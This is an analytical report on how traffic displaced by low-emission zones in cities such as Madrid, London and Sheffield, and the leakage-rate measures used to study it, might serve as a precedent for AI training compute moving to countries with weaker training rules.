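# Traffic displaced by low-emission zones as a precedent for AI training moving abroad

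## Low-emission zones, AI training rules and how leakage is measured

A low-emission zone (LEZ) is an area, usually the middle of a city, where vehicles that fail an emission standard may not drive or must pay to drive. Stockholm has had one since 1996, according to Urban Access Regulations, a website on such schemes. Many European cities have followed, mostly to cut the soot and nitrogen oxides that people breathe beside busy roads. One objection is that, because the rule applies only inside the zone, owners of old vehicles will drive around it and pollute other areas instead. Wolff (2014), in *Keep Your Clunker in the Suburb*, cites a 2008 survey in which 70% of drivers said they might drive around the zone rather than upgrade.

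Rules on training large AI models face the same objection as low-emission zones. If one country restricts training, a developer can use computers in another, just as a driver can go around a zone. Both are examples of displacement, which is activity that moves outside the reach of a rule because of the rule. How far the traffic evidence applies to AI depends on what each rule regulates and on finding a measure of displacement that works for both car journeys and computation.

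### How a zone works

Germany's low-emission zones use coloured stickers. A federal ordinance sorts cars, lorries and buses into four pollutant groups, mainly by how much PM10 they emit (dust particles less than 10 micrometres across, small enough to reach the lungs). Group 1, the dirtiest, gets no sticker; groups 2, 3 and 4 get red, yellow and green. The groups follow the Euro standards, the European Union's numbered emission limits for new vehicles. According to the Regierung der Oberpfalz (2022), a regional authority in Bavaria, green stickers go to diesels from Euro 4 upwards, Euro 3 diesels with a particle filter, and petrol cars from Euro 1 upwards with a regulated catalytic converter. Some owners can move their vehicle up a group by fitting a filter, without buying a new vehicle.

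Road signs mark the boundary of a low-emission zone, which can cover anything from a village to most of a city. In Wolff's figures, zones range from 2.5 square kilometres and 4,000 residents in Ilsfeld to 207 square kilometres and 590,000 residents in Stuttgart. Berlin's zone has 1.1 million residents on 88 square kilometres. Size matters for displacement because going around Ilsfeld takes a driver a few extra minutes, while somebody who lives in the middle of Berlin cannot avoid the zone.

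The sticker sits inside the windscreen, where an officer can check it. The fine for driving in without one is €100, with no penalty points, as the traffic lawyer Fromm (2022) explains in *Environmental badge and fines*. When Wolff wrote, it was €40 and a point on the licence. London uses cameras to read number plates and charges by the day. Milan's former Ecopass scheme charged drivers to enter the centre, with higher charges for dirtier vehicles. Drivers can pay a charge and carry on as before, but a ban removes that option, so the two may well push different numbers of people onto other roads.

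Zones also tighten their standards over time. In January 2008 Berlin banned only vehicles without a sticker, but from January 2010 it required a green one. Every German zone now admits only vehicles with green stickers, according to the Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency. *Umweltplakette* (Schultz, 2026) counts 36 such zones. (*Umweltplakette ade* (Hesse, 2026) reported that an electric car's special number plate has replaced the sticker since October 2026.) A polluting vehicle here means one that fails the standard of the zone under discussion, so which vehicles count as polluting depends on place and date. A diesel with a yellow sticker was legal in central Berlin in December 2009 but counted as a polluting vehicle there a month later.

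A fixed emission standard has less effect as the cars on the road get cleaner. More than 90% of cars now qualify for the green sticker, and the Umweltbundesamt concedes that the zones in their present form achieve hardly anything further. Munich kept tightening its rules. Open Data München's *Umweltzone* (2026) records a diesel ban that began in February 2023, with further stages to follow, in a zone that the city had enlarged to include the Mittlerer Ring, the ring road around the centre and therefore the obvious detour.

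### Training a model and running it

Training a large model means adjusting a very long list of numbers until the model does its task well. A language model's numbers produce gibberish at first. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, measures the error, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them can copy them and run the model on suitable computers anywhere.

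Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. According to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the total depends on the model's design, the number of weights, the volume and quality of the data, how often the developer reuses the data, and the training method. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of one. By this rule, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

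Running the finished model, called inference, doesn't adjust its weights and takes about two operations per weight for each token. The same model uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token it writes, so it would have to write 30 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did, which happens with enough users. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, even though a single training run takes far more compute than a single answer.

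Inference and training also differ in the number and size of their jobs. Inference consists of countless small jobs that continue for as long as people use the model. A large training run is a single, finite job on thousands of specialised chips, which are usually close together because communication over long distances wastes time. A rule on training therefore governs a small number of very large jobs, unlike a low-emission zone, which governs many individual vehicles.

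### Place, actor and market

A rule can apply to a place, an actor or a market. A low-emission zone applies to a place. A driver can be fined for using a road inside the zone, but not for driving the same vehicle one street outside it. A driving ban applies to an actor, and holds on every road in the country. The Euro standards apply to a market, so a manufacturer in Korea must meet them to sell new cars in the EU. People can't avoid a driving ban or the Euro standards by going around a zone.

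AI policy has examples of all three, though its example of a place rule is imperfect. It comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. As Sastry and colleagues describe it, the order required reports on any computing cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second, had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and stood in a single data centre. The physical installation triggered the duty, whatever anyone trained on it, and the reports had to give its location. But the duty fell on the cluster's owner and was only to report, so the rule was much weaker than the ban in Stuttgart's low-emission zone.

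The same order contained an actor rule, which applied based on what a company did. American AI companies had to notify the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences). They also had to share the results of tests in which experts try to make the model misbehave. Renting computers in another country would not by itself have exempted an American company.

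The EU's AI Act is a market-access rule, which means it applies to what a company sells or offers in a territory, regardless of where the company made it. The Act covers companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. A developer therefore cannot avoid it by moving machines abroad unless it also gives up its EU customers.

The traffic precedent therefore applies most directly to AI rules that depend on the host jurisdiction, the country or state where the training computers are located. Moving the computers abroad to avoid such a rule is like taking the ring road to avoid a low-emission zone. People who talk loosely about AI companies "fleeing regulation" often treat every rule as if it depended on where the computers are.

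### The leakage rate

The term "leakage" comes from climate policy. In *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth*, Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues (2025) quote the European Commission's definition of carbon leakage, in which businesses respond to the cost of climate policies by moving production to countries with laxer limits, and total emissions may rise as a result. They apply the idea to AI data centres. They study the price of carbon rather than rules on training, but their distinction between quick and slow responses applies to both. An operator can send a computing job to a distant data centre at short notice, or build its next data centre elsewhere, which takes years. Similarly, drivers can change route tomorrow, or change vehicle when they can afford to. Here, "compute leakage" means the movement of training compute to a jurisdiction with weaker training rules or none.

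Climate economists turned the worry into a ratio, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defined carbon leakage that way in 2007. For any rule, the leakage rate is

*L* = (increase in the activity outside the rule's reach that the rule causes) ÷ (decrease inside that the rule causes).

Suppose a zone removes 10,000 polluting vehicle-kilometres a day from the streets inside it, and 3,000 more appear outside. The leakage rate is then *L* = 3,000 ÷ 10,000 = 30%, and the total falls by 7,000. In general, the net reduction is the reduction inside multiplied by (1 − *L*), so a rule with 30% leakage achieves 70% of the reduction measured inside its boundary.

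Detours can push *L* above 100%. Suppose the 10,000 vehicle-kilometres come from 2,500 trips that each crossed the zone for 4 kilometres, and the way round is 6 kilometres. If 500 of those drivers go round and the rest switch to a clean vehicle or stay at home, the outside gains 500 × 6 = 3,000 vehicle-kilometres, which is the 30% above. If all 2,500 go round, it gains 15,000, so *L* is 150% and the zone has added 5,000 polluting vehicle-kilometres a day to the city as a whole. In general, *L* is the share of trips that divert multiplied by the ratio of the detour's length to that of the stretch it replaces. When the detour is 1.5 times as long, as it is here, *L* passes 100% once more than two thirds of the drivers take it.

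The leakage rate can also be negative, because people who buy a cleaner vehicle to enter the zone drive it elsewhere too. Suppose the 500 detours still add 3,000 polluting vehicle-kilometres outside the zone, but replacing vehicles removes 5,000 there. The outside change is then −2,000, *L* is −20%, and the total falls by 12,000, which is more than the fall inside the zone. Economists call any effect of a rule outside its area a spillover, and this one is beneficial. Wolff found that owners nearer to an LEZ adopted cleaner vehicles faster, so negative leakage could happen in practice.

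The same calculation applies to training compute, measured in FLOP. Suppose a country's training rule reduces training on its territory by 10²⁶ FLOP a year, and training elsewhere rises by 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year because of it. *L* is again 30%, and the world total falls by 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year.

A car that goes round a zone has to drive further, but a training run does not get longer by moving abroad. *L* would therefore exceed 100% only if a developer trained something bigger abroad than it would have trained at home, say 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, perhaps because the new site has cheaper power or room for more chips. For *L* to be negative, it has to count only the compute in runs that fail the rule's standard, which are the equivalent of polluting vehicles. This failing compute would fall abroad if a developer had to adopt a safety procedure at home and found it easier to use the same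 procedure in its foreign data centres. If it fell by 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP abroad and by 10²⁶ at home, *L* would be −20%.

*L* can also vary widely because AI training happens in large runs. If the rule affects only one run, and that run either moves abroad entirely or does not happen, the leakage rate is 100% or zero. Traffic leakage rates vary more smoothly because they combine the choices of thousands of commuters.

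### What would have happened anyway

Both halves of the ratio depend on what a rule causes, which is hard to measure. A traffic counter records how many vehicles passed, but not how many would have passed without the zone. Old vehicles disappear from the roads every year anyway, so a drop in their numbers can't all be credited to the zone. One remedy is to estimate what would have happened without it. Urban Access Regulations describes studies that compare the estimated emissions of vehicles in a zone with an estimate for the same streets without one. The accuracy of this comparison depends on the model used.

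Difference-in-differences uses a real place as the stand-in. It compares the change in places under a rule with the change over the same period in similar places without it. Some invented figures show why the subtraction matters:

| Polluting vehicle-kilometres a day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with a zone, inside the zone | 40,000 | 26,000 | −14,000 |
| City with a zone, outside the zone | 50,000 | 48,000 | −2,000 |
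| Similar city without a zone, centre | 40,000 | 36,000 | −4,000 |
| Similar city without a zone, outskirts | 50,000 | 45,000 | −5,000 |

Measured against the second city, which had no zone, the first city's zone had a leakage rate of 30%. It removed 10,000 in polluting traffic inside the zone (−14,000 minus −4,000) and added 3,000 outside (−2,000 minus −5,000). The first city's figures alone would give a leakage rate of about −14%, because polluting traffic fell on both sides of the line. But that ignores the second city's outskirts, where it fell by 5,000 without a zone.

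Wolff used this method on German air quality. His equation, without the controls for things like weather and holidays, is

ln(PM10) = α + β₁ · *after* + β₂ · *zone city* + β₃ · (*zone city* × *after*).

The term β₁ measures changes common to all the cities, β₂ measures lasting differences between the two sets of cities, and β₃ measures the remaining difference, which is roughly the percentage effect of the zone. He compared April to October 2008 with the same months of 2007. One version compared cities that had similar dust levels in 2005, but only four of them had a working zone. Another compared cities that opened zones early with nearby cities that had planned a zone but not yet opened it.

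The comparison assumes that pollution in the two sets of cities would have followed parallel trends without the zones. No one can prove this, but Wolff checked whether a city's earlier pollution predicted when it opened its zone. For monitoring stations beside main roads, it did not.

Comparisons can also be biased if the rule affects the comparison place, which is a particular problem when measuring leakage. The Umweltbundesamt reports results from 26 measuring stations in the Ruhr, corrected for the changes at background stations or at roadside stations outside the zones. This correction is reasonable if the outside stations show only the general trend. But if pollution fell by 2 units inside the zone and displaced traffic raised it by 1 outside, the corrected result would be a fall of 3, and displacement would have made the zone look more effective. If cleaner vehicles had improved the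 air outside, the correction would understate the zone's effect. Researchers want a nearby comparison city because it shares the weather and the economy, but displaced or replaced vehicles are also most likely to turn up there.

The comparison is even harder to make for AI, because there are few large developers and few countries that host large training runs, and a developer that leaves one country may move to the one used for comparison. Location alone is also not enough to establish leakage. Training at a data centre in Texas counts as compute leakage from Europe only if it would have taken place in Europe without the European rule. Schmid and colleagues find that AI computing capacity is mainly in the United States and China, whose climate policies are less strict than the EU's, but they treat this as a reason to ask whether carbon prices drove it there, not as evidence that they did.

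## Traffic and pollution outside the zone

A driver whose car is barred from a low-emission zone can pay, drive around it, go somewhere else, take public transport, stay at home or, given more time, buy a cleaner car. Only some of these choices add traffic to the roads outside. Economists have studied them most closely in Madrid, where the Madrid Central zone opened on 30 November 2018. Their results look contradictory, because traffic rose in the rest of the city but air pollution there did not.

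### The driver's choice

Madrid Central covered 4.7 square kilometres, less than 1% of the municipality. Diesel cars registered before 2006 and petrol cars registered before 2001, about a fifth of the cars in the region, could not enter without an exemption, which residents' cars had. Most newer petrol and diesel cars could enter only on certain conditions and had to use a car park, so their drivers could not drive through the zone to get elsewhere. Electric cars could come and go freely. The rule therefore diverted many vehicles that were not especially polluting.

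Drivers have reason to enter a zone anyway when the charge is small or a fine is unlikely. Madrid Central was a ban with no daily charge, so a driver who entered without permission risked only a €90 fine. If the city caught one such entry in ten, the expected cost would be €9. Until mid-March 2019 the city fined nobody, so the expected cost was zero. *Social Benefits and Private Costs of Driving Restriction Policies* (Galdon-Sanchez, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that pollution still dropped as soon as the zone opened. It dropped further once the fines began, so some drivers had probably ignored the rule before then.

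Driving around a low-emission zone helps only drivers whose destination is beyond it, and the cost of the detour depends on the zone's size. If Madrid Central were a circle, it would be 2.4 kilometres across, and driving halfway around its edge instead would add 1.4 kilometres. At 20 cents a kilometre and €12 for an hour of the driver's time, that distance and five lost minutes would cost about €1.30, far less than most people would pay to avoid a €90 fine. If Berlin's zone were a circle, it would be 10.6 kilometres across and the detour would add 6 kilometres. The detour costs less for drivers who would have crossed only the edge of the zone, or who plan a different route from further out. The cost also depends on the ring road, falling if traffic there is fast and rising if it is jammed.

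Drivers going somewhere inside the zone can still park at the edge and walk. If the zones were circular, no address in Madrid Central would be more than 1.2 kilometres from the boundary, about 15 minutes on foot, while the middle of Berlin's zone would be more than an hour's walk away. Small zones therefore lead more drivers to park, or look for a space, on the streets just outside.

Shoppers can change destination more easily than people who work in the centre, and Madrid's card payments show that many did. Galdon-Sanchez and colleagues found that people affected by the rule spent 21% less in shops inside the zone. IESE Insight's *What happens to local business when cars are banned from the streets?*, a summary from a business school where Gil is a visiting professor, reports that online spending by people living outside the zone rose by 12%. The two percentages refer to different sums of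 money, so the online increase may not have offset the loss in shops. Some shoppers presumably drove to shops elsewhere, which would add traffic there, while others ordered online and did not drive, though a van may have delivered their purchases.

Public transport works best for journeys to a dense city centre, where lines meet and parking is scarce. Its quality may explain why some schemes reduce traffic more than others. Bernardo, Fageda and Flores-Fillol (2020), in *Mitigating congestion in urban areas*, compared European urban areas between 2008 and 2019 and found that tolls reduced congestion more than low-emission zones did. They suggest this could be because cities usually combine tolls with public transport measures. Price could matter too, since tolls apply to clean cars as well as dirty ones.

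These choices change the traffic outside by very different amounts. The Madrid region's 2018 mobility survey recorded about 109,000 car trips a day into Madrid Central by people who lived elsewhere, averaging 11.3 kilometres. If one of these drivers takes the metro instead, driving falls by about 10 kilometres outside the zone and only about 1 kilometre inside. A driver who goes round adds at most 3.8 kilometres outside. One person who gives up the car for the day therefore offsets the extra driving of two or three who go round. But the reduction is spread over all the approach roads, while the detours are concentrated on a few streets at the edge, so traffic can get worse on those streets even when it falls across the city.

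### Madrid's traffic counts

Madrid has more than 4,000 traffic sensors in its roads, which report every 15 minutes. Tassinari (2024), in *Low emission zones and traffic congestion*, used detailed traffic data of this kind to compare the city before and after the Madrid Central zone opened. Traffic fell inside the zone and rose in all other areas of the city. According to Tassinari, this is likely because people travelling to the zone switched to public transport, while drivers going elsewhere changed their routes.

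The average fall in traffic flow was 8.1% inside the zone and the average rise at the surrounding sites was 3.3%, according to Williams, Chan and Ortiz (2025), in *Exploring the effects of Sheffield's clean air zone on air quality*, who cite Tassinari for comparison with their own city. It's tempting to read these two numbers as a leakage rate of 41%, but they are percentages of different totals. The leakage rate would be

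*L* = (3.3% × traffic outside) ÷ (8.1% × traffic inside).

*L* is 41% if the affected roads outside the zone carry as much traffic as those inside, 100% if they carry about two and a half times as much, and about 400% if they carry ten times as much. Since the zone covered less than 1% of the municipality, a 3.3% rise across all the rest would mean that Madrid Central created several times more traffic than it removed.

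Detours alone could hardly have raised traffic by 3.3% across the city. The mobility survey recorded more than six million car trips a day in the region, averaging 9.3 kilometres, or about 56 million vehicle-kilometres in total. If each detour added 3.8 kilometres outside the zone, some 145,000 drivers a day would have to go round Madrid Central instead of through it to raise that total by just 1%. That is more than the number who had been driving into the zone as a destination. A 3.3% rise is easy to believe on streets near the boundary, but if it extended across the city, something else probably contributed, such as a growing economy or roadworks. Tassinari compares traffic before and after the zone opened, without a similar city that had no zone to show how much traffic would have grown anyway.

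The sensors also count vehicles without recording their emission class. A fairly new petrol car that could no longer cross the centre of Madrid counts as displaced traffic but may add little to pollution. The leakage rate of polluting vehicles, the relevant measure for an emissions rule, could be well below the rate for all vehicles.

The reduction in traffic inside the zone shrank gradually and was gone after seven months. Tassinari considers this consistent with people replacing their cars with cleaner ones that the zone admitted. If so, some of the detours should have ended too, because those drivers no longer needed to avoid the zone. Fageda, who studied large European cities from 2018 to 2021, similarly suggests that zones may have reduced congestion more after the pandemic because people were replacing their cars more slowly.

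Politics may also have played a part in Madrid. The zone had been open for seven months at the end of June 2019, a few weeks after a city election whose winners wanted to dismantle it. Drivers who expected the rule to disappear had less reason to obey it or to buy a car that complied. Official registrations give some reason to doubt that the zone led drivers to buy cleaner cars. Between 2018 and 2019, the number of zero-emission vehicles rose by 63% in Madrid and by 62% in the rest of Spain.

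### Madrid's air

The air measurements are more favourable. Using difference-in-differences, Galdon-Sanchez and colleagues estimate that the zone immediately reduced congestion by 16% and nitrogen dioxide (NO2), an irritant gas that comes largely from diesel engines, by 19%. IESE Insight reports that the pollution did not reappear outside the zone, and takes this as a sign that people had changed their habits and not just their routes.

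In *Were traffic restrictions in Madrid effective at reducing NO2 levels?*, Salas, Perez-Villadoniga and colleagues separately analysed the measuring stations near the zone and found that NO2 fell significantly there too, though by less than at the station inside. They call this a positive spillover and conclude that the restrictions did not shift pollution from the centre to neighbouring areas.

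All these estimates for the inside of the zone depend on the station at Plaza del Carmen, the only one of Madrid's 33 air-quality stations within Madrid Central. A change in bus routes or building work on that square could alter the result, and there was no second station inside the zone to check it against. Traffic is measured in far more places, with more than a hundred sensors in the city for every air-quality station. If traffic increased on a street without a station, residents might breathe more NO2 without the increase appearing in the official measurements.

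### How both results can be true

The air on a road can get cleaner even as traffic increases. Traffic emissions equal vehicle-kilometres multiplied by average emissions per kilometre. If traffic rises by 3.3%, a 3.2% fall in the average cancels the increase, and an 8% fall leaves total emissions 5% lower. Such falls are plausible in a city where old diesels are disappearing and many of the diverted cars are fairly new. Exhaust also drifts between streets, so a station a few streets from the boundary measures some from the centre as well as from its own road. Its readings can therefore improve when emissions fall inside the zone, even while more cars pass it.

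Congestion inside the zone reportedly fell by 16% and traffic by 8.1%. The difference may arise because delay rises much faster than traffic once a road is nearly full. In a formula that traffic engineers commonly use, delay grows with the fourth power of traffic flow, so 8.1% fewer vehicles would mean about 29% less delay. The effect depends on how one measures congestion and how full the streets were, but it is not surprising that congestion fell about twice as much as traffic. The same formula implies that detours do disproportionate harm, because a few extra cars on a crowded ring road can delay everyone on it.

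The estimated effect also depends on the method. *What does science really say about Madrid Central?*, a web page about the research on the zone, compares the same calendar months with and without the restrictions and gives a fall in NO2 of about 36%, nearly twice the 19% from difference-in-differences. The two figures may not cover exactly the same months, but the gap suggests that a large part of the raw fall had causes other than the zone. NO2 in the centre had already fallen noticeably between 2017 and 2018, before Madrid Central could have affected it, and a windy spring can also lower NO2.

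General trends may also explain part of the disagreement in Madrid. The traffic increase Tassinari found outside the zone includes any background growth the study's design could not remove, while the air studies measured a pollutant that was declining regardless of the zone.

Displaced traffic distorts a difference-in-differences estimate more when it reaches more of the comparison stations. Suppose a researcher compares the station inside Madrid Central with the average of the other 32, and detours raise NO2 by 5% at three of these. The comparison average would rise by less than half a percent, so an estimated fall of 19% inside the zone would be off by less than half a percentage point. But the displacement would barely show in that average, and a researcher who looked only there could report that no traffic had moved. Salas and colleagues' separate analysis of nearby stations is better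 evidence against displacement than any citywide average, provided that some of those stations are on roads drivers would use to avoid the zone.

Ideally, a study would compare the zone, a ring around it, and areas too far away for the zone to affect. The change in the ring minus the change far away would measure the spillover. If NO2 fell by 20% inside the zone, 2% in the ring and 5% far away, the zone would have reduced NO2 by about 15 percentage points inside but raised it by about 3 in the ring, even though the air there also improved.

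### London's first zone

London's low-emission zone, which opened in 2008, shows that pollution can rise inside the boundary as well. Zhai and Wolff (2021), in *Air pollution and urban road transport*, estimated that PM10, the dust the zone was meant to reduce, rose by about 14.8% beside roads within the zone during the short, lenient first phase and fell by 5.5% during the longer, stricter second phase.

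The first result came from extra traffic, which outweighed the benefit of cleaner engines. At that stage the zone applied to heavy lorries but not yet to vans. The lorry fleet did get cleaner, but lorries and vans both drove more than before. The increase in van traffic is easier to explain, since a haulier can put a load into two exempt vans instead of one lorry that fails the standard. This is displacement even though the activity stayed on the same London streets, because it moved to vehicles the rule did not cover.

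The increase in lorry traffic is harder to explain. Zhai and Wolff suggest possible behavioural explanations, and they cite research on sunk costs, the money that people have already spent and try to justify by using what they bought. A firm that has just paid for a new lorry may want to keep it on the road. The extra driving would be a harmful spillover of fleet renewal, though a temporary one if the firm's enthusiasm wears off. The first phase was also short, so a temporary increase in construction or deliveries could have distorted the small amount of data.

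For their comparison, Zhai and Wolff left out stations along the boundary and up to 10 miles beyond it, because the zone might have affected the air there. Their result therefore cannot come from detours that polluted the air just outside the boundary or from a cleaner fleet that improved it. The remaining stations are safer for comparison but are in places less like London. More than 95% of the vehicles under the rule complied some months before the second phase ended, which fits the later improvement.

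### Sheffield's ring of sensors

Sheffield's low-emission zone, called a clean air zone in Britain, began in February 2023. It charges buses, taxis, vans and lorries that fail its standard, but not private cars. The zone includes the ring road around the city centre, so drivers of these vehicles can't avoid the charge by taking the most obvious detour. Exempting private cars and including the ring road should both keep displacement low.

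Williams and colleagues compared traffic before and after the zone opened, using 33 sensors outside the zone but within 2 kilometres of the city centre. Traffic rose significantly at 5 sensors, fell significantly at 14 and did not change significantly at the other 14. They conclude that there was no evidence of harmful spillover, because most sensors showed no increase.

That standard is too easy to meet. Detours concentrate on the few roads that lead round a zone, so displacement could well make a handful of roads busier while many others get quieter. If traffic had not changed anywhere, chance would produce about one significant increase in 33 such tests, not five. The five increases don't prove displacement either, because any street can get busier over a year for unrelated reasons, and the counts don't separate vans that would have had to pay from private cars that would not. It would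 help to know whether the five roads form a route around the centre and whether vans account for the increase.

Inside the zone, traffic around one air-quality station fell by 6%. The charge is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because it did not apply to private cars. The city also introduced a bus gate (a stretch of road that only certain vehicles may use) inside the zone, which could have kept cars out of the centre and moved some of them elsewhere.

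Whether Sheffield's zone appears to have reduced NO2 depends on which monitoring station is used to represent the city without a zone. Williams and colleagues corrected NO2 readings for the weather and compared the station inside the zone with two outside. NO2 fell by 1.45 micrograms per cubic metre more inside the zone than at the Barnsley Road station, but by 2.53 micrograms less than at Tinsley and 0.55 less than the average of the two.

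The zone may also have improved the air at the stations outside it. According to city figures, between November 2022 and October 2023 the share of vehicles failing the standard fell from 37% to 13% inside the zone and from 39% to 32% outside it. Firms that replaced vans because of the charge also drive the new ones in the suburbs. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison stations may therefore not be true controls. If they are not, the comparison would understate the zone's effect.

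### Across Europe

An unrepresentative monitoring station or a badly timed election can distort a study of one city, so a study of many cities is valuable even if it has less detail on each. In *Pollution, Density and Low Emission Zones*, Forteza and Labeaga (2026) divided 33 European countries into cells of one square kilometre and tracked PM2.5 (particles up to 2.5 micrometres across) in each from 2007 to 2022. They estimate that adopting a low-emission zone reduces exposure to PM2.5 by about 4% within the zone and about 1.8% across the city as a whole. Pollution also declines next to the boundary.

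These numbers are consistent only if the benefits extend beyond the zones or the zones cover much of each city. If the air improved by 4% inside a zone and stayed the same elsewhere, the zone would need to cover about 45% of the city to produce an average improvement of 1.8%. Forteza and Labeaga attribute the wider improvement to cleaner vehicles and to people using other means of transport, which they say outweigh displaced traffic. Their averages are compatible with some displacement but imply that the other effects are larger in a typical case.

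The smallest cities and the smallest zones show no detectable effect. Reductions are concentrated in large, dense cities and in cities whose zones are medium-sized relative to the urban area. This is consistent with the fact that drivers can easily go around a small zone, so they have little reason to change vehicles. But small zones are also hard to study with square-kilometre cells, and may have effects too small to detect. Madrid Central would fill fewer than five of these cells, and a zone the size of Ilsfeld's in Germany would fill fewer than three.

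The cells are also too large to show traffic moving from one street to the next. If a van leaves a street inside the boundary for a parallel one 300 metres away, both streets may lie in the same cell, and its average will hardly change. The 2024 draft, *Pollution, Density and Urban Access Regulations*, takes its pollution figures from a European Environment Agency map, which combines readings from measuring stations with statistical estimates for the places between them. Neighbouring cells are therefore not separate measurements. A fall in pollution at a station inside a zone may also lower the estimates for cells next to it, which could account for some of the apparent spillover.

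PM2.5 is a poor way to detect detours, because many of the particles form in the air from gases that power stations and factories emit as well as vehicles, and they can drift a long way. According to the draft, the cities adopting restrictions also tend to be bigger, denser and more polluted than the rest, which makes it difficult to find suitable cities for comparison. The 2026 results are good evidence that low-emission zones don't generally make their surroundings dirtier, but much weaker evidence about any particular road.

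A zone can also worsen the air around it without moving any traffic. *Effectiveness, Spillovers, and Well-Being Effects of Driving Restriction Policies* (Zaklan, Sarmiento and Wägner) found that German zones reduced coarse particles and NO2 but increased ozone, and that the increase was detectable up to 25 kilometres away. Fresh exhaust contains nitric oxide, which destroys ozone, so less exhaust can leave more ozone in the air. The effect was strongest in spring and summer, when sunlight makes ozone form faster. Someone who measured only ozone in the suburbs might therefore blame displaced cars for an increase caused by less exhaust in the centre.

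### When homes and jobs move

All these studies cover a few months or years, in which most people keep the same home and job. Over a longer time, a zone may also change where people live and where firms set up, which could move traffic much farther away. Madrid Central provides no evidence on this because the city fined drivers for only about 16 months before a court suspended the zone in July 2020, and the pandemic disrupted travel during the last few of those months.

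Gossiaux and Bahlali (2026), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Urban Air Quality Policies*, therefore used a model of the Paris region in which workers choose where to live, where to work and how to commute, and firms can relocate too. These choices determine how many cars use each route and how much those cars emit. A separate equation calculates how the wind spreads the emissions, which gives the pollution in each place. Pollution makes a place less attractive to live in. The model repeats these steps until it reaches an equilibrium, where nobody would gain by changing their choices.

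Gossiaux and Bahlali simulate a zone much stricter than any real one, with a ban on commuting within or through Greater Paris in any car with a combustion engine. The ban greatly reduces car use and traffic emissions, but part of the gain is lost because some workers and firms relocate to the outskirts, where people depend more on cars. A calculation that kept everybody in place would overestimate the environmental benefit. It would also overestimate the burden on the public, since people can escape the ban's inconvenience by moving house or changing jobs.

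An earlier version of the 2026 paper, *The General Equilibrium Effects of Urban Air Quality Policies*, suggests that relocation offsets little of the environmental gain. Its simulated zone contained the homes of 47% of the region's working population and the workplaces of 62%. Commuters could drive to, from or within it only in an electric car. Emissions from car traffic fell by 75%, and people's average exposure to nitrogen oxides fell by 25%, although the average distance between home and work grew by 6 kilometres. Ignoring relocation exaggerated the environmental gain "only very slightly". These figures give only a rough idea of the size of the offset, because other results changed between versions. Relocation made the cost to the public much larger in the earlier version but makes it smaller in the 2026 paper.

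The number of car commuters in the earlier simulation fell to a tenth, while emissions fell to a quarter. If both figures describe the same group of commuters, the remaining drivers emitted on average at least two and a half times as much as drivers had before. They would mainly be people with long journeys in places with poor public transport.

In the earlier simulation, people also moved both into Paris and out to distant towns. The population of Paris grew by up to 30%, as cleaner air and the chance to live near work without a car attracted new residents. Places just outside the zone, up to about 35 kilometres from the centre of Paris, lost residents, but their air became cleaner, mostly because fewer commuters drove through them to the city. The most polluted area shifted from Paris to the surroundings of the A86, the motorway that marks the zone's boundary and is exempt from its rules.

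In the model, the ban produces a beneficial spillover over a wide area, a polluted strip at the boundary and some growth far away. None of this has happened, and the results depend on assumptions about how much people mind pollution, how readily they move and how much more an electric car costs. The earlier version also left out congestion, which would matter a good deal on a motorway that had become the only way round. As electric cars get cheaper, fewer people need to relocate to avoid the ban, so the offset should shrink.

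### Nearby roads and distant ones

Drivers usually take the shortest detour that works, so displaced traffic should be heaviest at the boundary and thin out quickly with distance. Displacement to distant roads needs another cause. Some drivers may choose a motorway far out over crowded streets near the zone, and others may shop in another suburb or eventually move. The traffic increase that Tassinari found in every other part of Madrid is the only measurement here that supports a wide effect, but general traffic growth could also produce it. The air measurements of Salas and colleagues and the European averages of Forteza and Labeaga both point to cleaner air outside the zones.

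There is therefore little evidence that low-emission zones push traffic onto distant roads. A small zone that blocks through traffic will probably make some streets near its edge busier, at least until drivers change their cars or the city stops enforcing the rule. No study reviewed here measures a leakage rate for polluting vehicle-kilometres. That would require counting vehicles by emission class on roads at various distances from the zone, and doing the same in a city without one.

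This makes Madrid a limited precedent for AI training moving abroad. A detour of a kilometre or two takes little time or fuel and is easy to reverse, and the driver still reaches the same destination. Sending a training run to another country's data centres is more like the moves in the Paris model, where firms and workers weigh the rule against everything else that makes a location attractive. The only evidence in the traffic literature on that slower kind of displacement comes from a simulation.

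## Vehicles replaced, scrapped or sold elsewhere

A low-emission zone can influence which car a driver buys next and what happens to the old one. Cars last for years, so these effects last much longer than a detour. An old diesel stops polluting if it is scrapped, but if its owner sells it to someone in another town, it keeps polluting there, and the zone has displaced its pollution much further than a detour would.

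### Why a zone changes what people buy

Upgrading a car costs much more than a detour around a zone. When Wolff wrote, moving up one sticker class in Germany cost $800 to $2,500 for a car and $7,000 to $22,000 for a lorry or other large vehicle. The middle of the car range, about €1,100 at the exchange rate he used, would pay for about 850 detours at €1.30 each, the figure from the Madrid example. That is nearly two years of driving around the zone twice every working day. Somebody who crosses the zone once a month would never recover the cost of upgrading.

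When a driver needs another car anyway, complying costs only the difference in price between a car that meets the standard and one that doesn't. Wolff points out that even people who seldom visit the centre may pay a little more to keep the option of driving there. Buyers also have to think about resale, since a car that can't enter the city is harder to sell there. A zone should therefore affect which car people buy more than when they buy it.

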